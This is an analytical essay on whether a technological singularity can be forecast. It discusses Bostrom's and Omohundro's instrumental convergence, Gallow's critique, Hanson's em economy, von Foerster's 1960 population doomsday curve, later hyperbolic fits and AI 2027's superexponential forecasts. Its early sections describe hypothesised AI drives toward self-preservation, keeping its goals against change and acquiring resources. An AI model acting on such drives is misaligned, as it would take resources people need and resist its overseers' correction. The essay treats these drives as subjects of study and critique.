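Bostrom didn't think a superintelligence would rebel against its given values in favour of something worthier. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) later called this idea predictability through design competence. If the designers can give an agent a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The paper added predictability through inheritance, where a machine copied from a human brain might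 keep some of the person's motives, unless the copying or later improvements corrupted them.

The word "if" matters much more in Bostrom's 2012 paper than in his 1998 comment. In 1998 he expected the machine to share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought it was probably easier, technically, to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. If a serious mistake is the likely result, the possible end states include everything that builders might produce by accident, and nobody can confidently assign probabilities to them.

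Knowing the value might not be enough to predict the outcome, either. Bostrom asked what the universe would have to look like to contain the greatest possible amount of pleasure, and nobody knows. A forecaster might be certain that the world was heading for that state and still be unable to describe it.

Goals can also change, and Bostrom gave several reasons why an agent might deliberately alter its final goals. It might make itself value promise-keeping as an end in itself, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. It might drop part of a goal that took more resources to store than it was likely to be worth. It might want to become a different sort of agent, as some people want to become more compassionate. Agents would still generally tend to keep their goals, but exceptions have more time to occur when a forecast reaches centuries ahead.

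### Goals that most goals share

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro suggested a way round the problem of unknown goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include a system's drives to model its own operation and to improve itself.

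Bostrom put the idea in terms of sub-goals and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for reaching almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can work towards its goal then.
- Keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would not pursue them.
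- Better thinking, because it leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it yields more from the same materials.
- Resources, because nearly every project uses matter and energy.

Even an agent with a modest goal could want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagined one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if nothing else is worth more to it. Bostrom predicted that a single superintelligence without rivals would use self-copying spacecraft to spread its project outward in a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light. He had already made that forecast in 1998.

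If Bostrom is right about resources, machines are less likely to occupy the separate niche Nielsen describes, because they will seek energy and matter, which people also want.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her desires. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to every possible way the world could be, with higher numbers for the ways she wants more. He draws these numbers at random and asks whether Sia is more likely to choose one kind of act than another.

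For most of Bostrom's list, Gallow finds no general reason to expect better than even odds. If two acts lead to different results, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. If all Sia wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself smarter first would delay the milk. Gallow also objects that Bostrom too readily infers what an agent will try to get from what would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

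Three tendencies pass his test. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that give her more options later.

He illustrates the last of these with a game in which Sia is offered one prize a day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and she ranks them at random, the first has a 20% chance of being her favourite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits on day one. But this tendency to keep choices open can work against survival. If the safe option ends the game and a round of Russian roulette leads survivors to another choice, the same tendency makes her more likely to choose the roulette.

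Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. Even a real tendency can be of little use to a forecaster. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but it would still be a bad bet that any given person will choose 500,000,000.

Gallow's result depends heavily on drawing desires at random. Most of the desires he draws from are ones no builder would aim for, such as wanting one exact arrangement of the world's atoms and nothing else. People will train a real system for some purpose, and Gallow grants that this might make it more likely to want that purpose than something random, but he sets the point aside. Energy and computers are obviously useful for open-ended purposes such as making money, winning wars or curing diseases. So a forecaster who knows only the general type of goal can probably rely on some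 of Bostrom's list, though a forecaster who doesn't know even that can rely on much less of it.

Supporters of these predictions don't promise much detail. The philosopher John Danaher, in a post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, wrote that convergence makes the behaviour of a superintelligence "slightly more predictable". Bostrom warned that an agent might pursue the sub-goals by clever methods that would never occur to us, possibly using undiscovered physics. He also admitted that competition between superintelligences complicates the predictions in ways people don't yet fully understand.

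### Understanding minds abler than our own

Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison, that people have already crossed the threshold of abstract thought, also bears on forecasting. He thought Vinge pictured all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence, where each finds those well above it incomprehensible. Hanson argued that, according to our theories of language, logic and computation, the important distinction is between general systems and far more restricted ones. He counted even some quite stupid computer programs as general, along with people, because such programs can handle almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail.

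He also noted that groups of people already understand things that none of their members does, and manage systems too complex for any one person, so the limits of individuals are not the relevant ones. As an example of how fast people can master a strange subject, he mentioned how much they had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

Another contributor to the discussion compared the gap between people and superintelligences to the gap between an old computer and a new one with far more memory. Either computer can in principle run the other's programs, while a wristwatch can't run them. Similarly, a reader of Arbital objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper.

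In practice this would be hopeless. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce a three-minute move. Even then, the person might not see why the move was good. Hanson's argument makes it plausible that people could understand much about abler minds if someone explained it to them. It helps forecasters less, because they have to describe those minds now, before anyone can explain them.

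Hanson has nonetheless tried to make such a forecast. His 1998 paper analysed an economy in which people can run scanned human brains as software. He later expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is such a copy. He assumes one new technology and applies standard economics and other social science to everything else.

Hanson reaches his conclusion about wages using only supply and demand, without any insight into superhuman thoughts. If anyone can copy a skilled worker for the price of a computer, employers will keep making copies as long as a worker earns more than a copy costs to run. The supply of workers therefore grows until wages fall close to that cost.

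The argument about growth is similar. In a standard textbook model, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is machinery and L is labour. Doubling only the machinery multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because there are too few workers to use it. If factories can also make workers, machinery and labour can double together, which doubles output. The economy can then double about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves and their workforce. The 1998 paper estimated a doubling time of months, and the book estimated roughly a month. The book also describes cities, families and office life among the ems, most of whom are copies of a few hundred especially productive people.

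Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Hanson's 1998 paper doesn't model an agent smarter than any existing human, or address whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones. The same objection applies to much of *The Age of Em*, since ems are human minds that run faster and in greater numbers. Vinge thought copied humans would be one of the easier cases to predict. The book therefore shows that people can reason in detail about a world full of artificial minds, but it mostly leaves out the smarter-than-human minds on which Vinge based his claim.

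Detail is a strength in a forecast, but it also makes the whole forecast less likely to be right. If a scenario contains ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. The broad claim about wages may be right even if nearly everything Hanson says about family life is wrong.

### If nobody could know anything

Bostrom pointed out that if all these efforts were bound to fail, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well. But most people who discuss the subject think it matters how carefully people build the machines. This practical argument doesn't prove that the unknowability claim is false, because a claim can be inconvenient and still be true. A doctor who learns that a disease has no treatment loses any reason to prefer one drug to another, but would be wrong to conclude that a treatment must exist.

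The argument does show that people can't consistently call the singularity unknowable and also give firm advice about it. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky refused to say what life would be like after the singularity, then answered "Yes" when asked whether it would be a good thing. He admitted that he couldn't model it. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good and bringing it about, which is itself a forecast of what they would know and do. By the time of the later essays on Kasparov and Deep Blue, he had rejected the idea that we are helpless about smarter minds.

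Bostrom's argument can also support a weaker conclusion about how to act. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to total unknowability, and a 10% probability to a world in which a certain precaution raises the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. In the unknowable case, she has no reason to think the precaution helps or harms, so that case doesn't affect her decision. Her expected gain is therefore 0.1 × 5, or half a percentage point. If the precaution is easy enough to take, she should take it, even though she thinks it will probably make no foreseeable difference. Trying to steer the singularity can therefore be justified even for someone who strongly doubts that anyone can foresee it, as long as she isn't certain.

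### Fog and walls

A defender of unknowability can still object that the successful examples come from unusually restricted settings. In the Arbital article *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it won't do anything surprising in the room around it. The program's designers decided what moves it could make, whereas nobody has a complete list of the moves available in the open world. Yudkowsky notes that an AI could surprise us there even if it were less capable than we are overall, by searching among options that people find hard to explore. A forecaster who knows such a system's goal may still fail to foresee its side effects, which may be the part of the outcome that matters most to bystanders.

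The more serious difficulty is that our concepts may not apply after a singularity. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that people carry over assumptions from the present world that ultimately rest on evolution, human-scale physics and dealings between mortals. He asked whether conflicting goals, limited resources or multiple separate agents would still exist. Economics depends on all three. If minds can merge and divide at will, it isn't clear who earns a wage or who trades with whom, and a forecast about wages would be neither right nor wrong.

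Bostrom considered a case of this in 2012 and responded by revising the concept of self-preservation. Software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their personalities until the population was more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. Self-preservation would then mean little, since there would be no definite self to preserve. He suggested that an agent could instead be said to survive if its goals do. This is encouraging, because a present-day human noticed the problem and found a possible repair, but the defender is worried about problems that nobody has imagined yet.

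Bostrom granted that posthumans might be incomprehensible to us in one sense. If the universe were full of blissful experiences, we might know that they existed but not what they felt like. He thought we could still predict many aspects of how posthumans would think and behave.

Hanson's image of a fog, in which some things stay visible longer than others, fits this mixture better than Vinge's image of a wall. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind may thicken the fog somewhat, so he could agree with Vinge that their arrival makes forecasting harder. In Hanson's picture, we would remain almost as confident that nobody will signal faster than light, become moderately less confident that powerful agents will want energy, and could lose all confidence in predictions about which laws people will live under.

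Coarse questions should stay answerable longer than exact ones. Yudkowsky made a related point using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that, as layers of uranium were added, the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to make a calculation like that about self-improving AI, but Yudkowsky hoped it might still be possible to say whether continued additions would eventually start a runaway reaction.

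However, the outcomes people most want to forecast can be hard to predict. Whether humans survive is about as coarse as a question can be, but the answer depends on the goals of minds that don't exist yet, and physical limits such as the speed of light have no bearing on it. A forecaster may be able to rule out many strange futures and still have little basis for predicting whether humans will survive.

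## Whether growth curves contain a date

Forecasters who extrapolate an exponential curve have to choose a threshold on it, as Kurzweil did when he defined the Singularity as a billionfold increase in intelligence. A hyperbolic curve seems not to need a threshold, because its formula reaches infinity at a particular date. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois used such a formula to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, so we can now compare the whole forecast with what happened.

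### Why some formulas reach infinity

Suppose that a quantity x grows according to this equation, in which a is a positive constant:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

Dividing by x gives the growth rate, a·x^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is always a and x grows exponentially. After a time t it equals x₀e^(at), which is finite however long anyone waits. If ε is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as x gets larger. Collecting the x terms on one side and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

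x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = εat

As x grows, x^(−ε) shrinks towards zero. It reaches zero, and x becomes infinite, at

t = x₀^(−ε)/(εa)

Equivalently, if the growth rate today is g, the time left is 1/(εg). A quantity that now grows by 3% a year has about 33 years left if ε is 1, about 330 years if ε is 0.1, and about 3,300 years if ε is 0.01.

Any positive ε, however small, produces a date. With ε at 0.01, a thousandfold increase in x raises the growth rate only from 3% to about 3.2%. Historical records are too rough to show such a small change, so nobody could use them to tell this curve from an exponential one, which has no date.

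The same thing happens with doubling times. In this equation each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, ε is about 0.15 and the total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The first ten doublings take 26 months and the first thirty take a little over 38. Infinitely many fit in before month 40.

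### The calculation of 1960

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their numbers level off. The physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Mora and Amiot, argued in *Doomsday* (1960) that people may be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. If the coalitions become strong enough, the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at avoiding hazards and producing food, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

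They expressed this as a growth rate of a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people. This is the equation above with ε equal to 1/k. They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of others, and looked for the constants that fitted best. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly inversely proportional to the number of years left, and it doubles in about half of the time that remains.

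The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, so the calculation could not single out a day. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The 13th is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, and most later writers take the choice as a joke, although the paper does not explain it. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that he and his co-authors had first planned for humanity to "choke" to death, then changed this to being squeezed to death, which is clearer and funnier. Von Foerster defended the article in print but never wrote about population again, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

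The paper's subtitle made the forecast conditional, stating that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper also proposed avoiding this by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. Others often left out the condition. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary.

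Part of the paper's appeal was its claim that the date was stable. Using the same formula and the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could supposedly have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But someone first has to choose the formula, and this one reaches infinity for every positive value of k, so the data could change the date but could not show that there was none. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) summarises an article in which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse argues similarly that the way a model is built limits in advance what results it can give, and that von Foerster took advantage of this.

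The formula also fails when run backwards, because it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. The paper offered this as a bit of fun and admitted that its assumption about communication would lose its meaning in the distant past. It was less cautious about the future, concluding with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

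### What happened to the population

Many experts scorned the work. Letters to *Science* called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Two years later, Harold Dorn remarked that no forecast had ever proved unreliable so quickly (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026).

Dorn was wrong about how long it would take. Pielke (2026), a writer on science policy, calculates that the formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 5.0 billion for 1990, both close to the real numbers, but 26.6 billion for 2020. The table compares the formula with the years in which the population passed each round number.

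| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 2022 | 8 | 37 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 205 at the start of the year |

For about thirty years after the forecast, there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 *Science* published Stuart Umpleby's article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which his *Papers on World Population* lists among later checks on the equation. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, while SciTechDaily says it fell behind from about 1993. The actual and predicted populations must have crossed at around that time.

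The growth rate fell below the rate the formula implied well before the population fell below the curve. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year on average, while the formula implied 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 actual growth slowed to 1.7%, while the formula implied 2.1%. From 1987 to 1999 the figures were 1.5% and 3.0%. The population was still about 14% above the curve in 1974, so the curve took roughly two decades to catch up. Somebody who checked only the totals in 1990 would therefore have thought the forecast a great success, although the acceleration it relied on had ended a generation earlier.

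*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (Popular Science, 2026) quotes the biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Estimates of when population growth was fastest range from 1963 to about 1970. The demographer Dean Spears explained in the same article that populations had boomed because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more babies. He added that specialists already knew the cause in 1960. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them.

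This suggests that the coalition argument failed in assuming that success would always lead to faster population growth. People did keep finding ways to feed themselves, as von Foerster expected, but those who became richer and better educated, and who could get contraception, chose smaller families. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, which is about what von Foerster and his coauthors had recommended.

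In October 2026, *Science* published an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall on the forecast. As Nautilus reports it, he considers the mathematics sound and notes that the hyperbola was more accurate than conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. In his view, the mistake was to treat the conditions of the time as permanent. He imagines an observer in 200 BC who extends the trend of the Neolithic period, when farming spread, and so expects the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

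Birchenall ends with a joking doomsday forecast of his own. He calculates that if the world's population shrank like Japan's, which falls by 0.77% a year, nobody would be left by 5 May 3108. At a constant 0.77%, nearly two million people would still be alive on that date, so he presumably used a different curve or stopping point. The example shows again how much a date depends on choices the reader may not see.

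### Later fits and their dates

The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, repeated the exercise with United Nations population estimates from year 0 to 1998. They also used estimates of world output and several stock-market indices, including a Dow Jones series extended back to 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially. When they fitted a simple power law to population without fixing the date in advance, the best fit gave a date of about 2078.

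They thought they could improve the formula by adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, since physicists have found similar patterns in some materials before they break. The new formula had seven adjustable constants. To test it, they refitted it to eight versions of the population data with different points added or removed. The version that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different answer, and from the other seven they derived a date of 2052, give or take ten years. A more elaborate formula put the singularity of the Dow Jones at 2053.

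The agreement that Johansen and Sornette found remarkable is weaker evidence than it seems, because population, output and share prices influence one another and so are not independent. They also discarded most of their Dow Jones fits because the constants fell outside the range they had decided to accept. The best fit implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

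They regarded the date as the centre of an abrupt change to a different kind of growth, not as a point where anything would become infinite, and they knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They compared this to a coin spinning down on a table. In theory the coin wobbles ever faster and completes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but friction stops it just before it can do so. On this reading, the slowdown is a sign that the transition has begun. However, a theory that treats both faster and slower growth as signs of the same approaching date is of very little use for forecasting.

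In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model assumes that growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but it also includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible histories and dates for infinite output. The median date was 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took this result as evidence that the world economy is unstable over long periods. Output has an advantage over population as a measure because it can keep accelerating when people have fewer children, if machines and ideas make up for the missing workers. But world output has grown more slowly since the 1960s, when it grew by about 5% a year.

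In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Yakovenko plotted 1/N, the inverse of the human population, against time, using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. If growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000, the data followed a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000, 1/N fell more slowly than that line.

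Yakovenko's account of earlier periods does more damage to the idea of a stable date. He found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, then a slow acceleration until 1700. A formula of the form

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

describes both, where T and C are constants. When the population is small, the first term is the larger one and growth is nearly exponential. As the population increases, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Yakovenko derived this from a feedback much like von Foerster's, in which more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge lets the population grow faster.

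With the constants that fit the data up to 1700, the formula reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1693 the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and Yakovenko had to fit new constants, which gave 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Someone who used his curve in 1690 would have dated the singularity 1,100 years later than someone who used it in 1990. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years.

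| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, AD 0–1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, AD 0–1998 | about 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, AD 0–1998 | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC–2019 | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko, early phase | Population, 10,000 BC–AD 1700 | 3130 |
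| Yakovenko, industrial phase | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |

Even without the early phase, the dates range over about fifty years, although most of these researchers were describing the same population. They vary this much because a later date with a steeper curve looks much like an earlier date with a gentler one. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the exponent changed only from 0.88 to 1.01 to 1.14. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants and suggests trying 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also fits reasonably well.

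Yakovenko chose 2030 partly because it worked best with the data after 2000. Growth was no longer hyperbolic in those years, so he had to assume how it would depart from the hyperbola. He used a curve from quantum physics that replaces the infinity with a smooth peak. His new forecast was that the population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062.

Early evidence is against his curve. The United Nations' 2026 figure of 8.3 billion is already above his maximum. The comparison isn't exact, because he used World Bank figures, which he says are slightly lower in recent years. But his curve implies average growth of under 0.6% a year between 2022 and 2026, while the UN figures imply roughly 0.9%. UN demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

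### Can the data show a hyperbola at all?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show that growth was hyperbolic. The estimates may fit equally well with a few phases of roughly exponential growth, separated by transitions such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In that case growth sped up over history, but the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy in a way that would lead to infinite output.

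Suppose historians estimate that a population grew from 100 million to 200 million over a thousand years, or about 0.07% a year. If each estimate could be wrong by 30% either way, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.13%. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise steadily as the population rises, and nobody can check this with data so poor that the rates are uncertain by a factor of almost twenty.

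Fitting curves to historical population data also risks circularity. Johansen and Sornette noted that all world population figures for past centuries come from some sort of statistical model. They had only three figures for the years before 1500. If a historian filled a gap by drawing a smooth curve between two guesses, a physicist who later finds a smooth curve in the numbers may be detecting the historian's interpolation rather than a pattern in population growth.

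Better data exist for the last few centuries, and nobody disputes that growth accelerated during them. But a single acceleration is consistent with both theories. When an economy moves from a slow exponential phase to a fast one, its growth rate rises for a while and then levels off. During the rise, growth looks hyperbolic, and fitting a hyperbola to it will give a date for a singularity.

Yakovenko's results can support either side. He used hyperbolic formulas, but he needed separate constants for the industrial era, and his earliest data fit an exponential. Hanson's three growth modes, described earlier, fit similar history without any finite date. If Garfinkel is right, the present phase could last for centuries or a new one could begin next year, and the curve gives no reason to forecast one over the other.

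### The same curve in AI forecasts

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the slowdown in growth as a singularity that was cancelled. More people had produced more ideas, which allowed still more people to live, until larger economies stopped leading to larger families. He suggests that AI could restore this loop by letting money buy researchers directly. This would be Good's feedback, but through a larger workforce rather than a smarter machine, and it is a reason to look for hyperbolic growth in measurements of AI.

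But a hyperbola can also come from the person fitting the curve rather than from the data. In a playful blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen rejects exponential curves for AI because they never reach infinity and explains that "We need a function that hits infinity at a finite time." He therefore assumes that there is a date before looking at any data, and uses the fit only to estimate it.

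The AI Futures Project used a curve of this shape in forecasts for its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI systems would write software better than the best human engineers. They gave substantial weight to ordinary exponential growth, but also to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times on that curve add up to ten times the length of the first, so the horizon reaches infinity after that much time.

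They had reasons to expect doublings to get easier. An AI system that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year project, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks might require several. Progress had also been faster in 2024 than in earlier years.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique arguing that the forecasters had not justified this curve and that it fit METR's past measurements poorly. He also noticed that the model's starting horizon made surprisingly little difference to the result. The table shows why, assuming the first doubling takes four months. Each row starts about a thousand times further from the goal than the row above.

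| Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes four months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

A system that starts a million times further back needs an extra 80 months on the exponential assumption, but only an extra 12 on the superexponential one. If a forecaster applies the same first doubling time to any starting point, then on the superexponential assumption even an AI system that can barely do anything will become superhuman within 40 months. The date therefore depends little on what the system can do today, which METR measured, and a great deal on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which the forecasters chose by judgment. If each doubling took 5% less time, the curve would reach infinity after 80 months instead of 40.

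Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model. He still defended a curve that reaches infinity, using an argument that does not apply to population. He argued that if a system were better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate might stay above one half however long the task, which would make its horizon infinite.

Lifland's argument seems right as far as it goes. A similar quantity would be the distance at which a horse beats a car in half of their races. If the car wins at every distance, no finite distance fits, even though neither the horse nor the car has done anything infinite. Unlike an infinite population, which is impossible, an infinite time horizon just describes a very capable machine, so a singularity alone is not a reason to reject the AI curve.

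The argument still does not establish a date. If such machines ever exist, the horizon must become infinite at some time, but the argument is consistent with a curve that does so in 2028 or in 2060. The horizon might also grow exponentially for decades and then become infinite after a single invention. METR's own data had favoured an exponential, so the evidence for a superexponential curve came mostly from arguments about future tasks.

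In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model and pushed back its estimate for full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier. These revisions are reasonable responses to criticism and new evidence, but the date depends on the forecasters' assumptions as well as the growth curve, since reconsidering one assumption can shift it by years.

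### What an infinity in a formula licenses

Von Foerster was right that the population would have become infinite in late 2026 if it had kept to the formula. Since a population cannot become infinite, anyone in 1960 could have concluded that growth would stop following the formula before then. As Pielke puts it, von Foerster and his coauthors showed that the trend could not continue for another century, and it didn't.

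This conclusion sets only a latest possible date for the failure, which may come much earlier. The Week mentions an objection from demographers that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months in about the middle of 2025, so this limit brings the deadline forward by only a year and a half. A slightly more realistic limit assumes that every woman of childbearing age, roughly a quarter of all people, has a baby every year and that nobody dies. The population would then grow by about 25% a year, and the formula requires faster growth than that from late 2022. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s.

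An infinity in a growth curve also doesn't show what will replace the old pattern of growth. In 1960, famine, nuclear war and contraception would each have kept the population finite. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" mocked pessimists for expecting starvation and predicted that people would be squeezed to death instead, but its equation supported neither outcome. An economic curve leaves at least as many possibilities open. Output could level off or collapse, or it could grow much faster than today at a new constant rate, as Hanson expects, without ever becoming infinite.

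Even the deadline is only as reliable as the evidence that ε is greater than zero. In 1960, the previous few centuries of world population growth provided fairly strong evidence for this. Under the formula, the growth rate should have kept rising until 2026, but it began to fall within about ten years.

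## Whether forecasts get worse as change speeds up

Von Foerster's population formula worked well for about thirty years and then failed badly. A single forecast can't show how quickly forecasts generally lose accuracy. Measuring that requires collecting many forecasts with different lead times (the time between a forecast and the event) and plotting their errors against lead time. The prediction horizon is the lead time at which the error reaches that of an uninformed guess.

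Hanson's image of a fog implies that forecast error rises gradually, and faster for some subjects than for others, while Vinge's image of a wall implies that error would jump for almost everything at about the same date. If the argument from speed is right, forecasts made one year ahead should be less accurate in a fast-changing decade than in a slow one.

### Weather

Meteorologists have the best measurements of forecast error because they forecast every day and soon find out how well they did. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz took 100 days of forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF. He compared forecasts made at different ranges for the same day with one another and with the actual weather. The differences between forecasts show how fast a small disagreement grows inside the model, which limits how good any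 forecast could become, while the errors against the actual weather show how good forecasts already are. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could probably become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, put the horizon for weather forecasts at around ten days. It had lengthened by about a day per decade for several decades, and whether it can keep lengthening indefinitely depends on the way small errors grow.

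In ordinary chaos, errors grow exponentially at some rate λ until they reach a maximum E∞, when the forecast no longer resembles the real weather. If the initial error is E₀, the horizon is

t = (1/λ) ln(E∞/E₀)

Halving the initial error always extends the forecast by the same number of days. Long extensions therefore require a much smaller initial error, but there is no final limit to how far ahead a forecast can reach.

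In 1969, Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may be much less predictable than the growth of large-scale errors alone would suggest. Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. An error in an eddy soon causes an error in the cloud, and eventually in the storm.

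Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 km wide and gives useful forecasts for seven days. Boxes half as wide let it include smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

Weather forecasts never reach past 14 days, however small the model's grid boxes are, because each reduction in box size adds less time than the last and the additions have a finite sum. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date because its successive doubling times also have a finite sum.

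Brisch and Kantz describe this with an error growth rate of aE^(−β), which gets larger as the error E gets smaller. The horizon is then

t = (E∞^β − E₀^β)/(aβ)

The values 0.1 for a and 0.63 for β, with E∞ set to 1, are estimates from data points read off a published graph for an American forecasting model. The table compares the horizon from the paper's formula with the horizon for exponential growth with a three-day doubling time.

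| Initial error, as a share of the maximum | Horizon if errors double every three days | Horizon with Brisch and Kantz's values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 20 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 30 days | 15.7 days |
| 0.01% | 40 days | 15.8 days |
| approaching zero | no limit | 15.9 days |

With exponential growth, measurements ten times as good always add ten days. With the power law, they soon add almost nothing.

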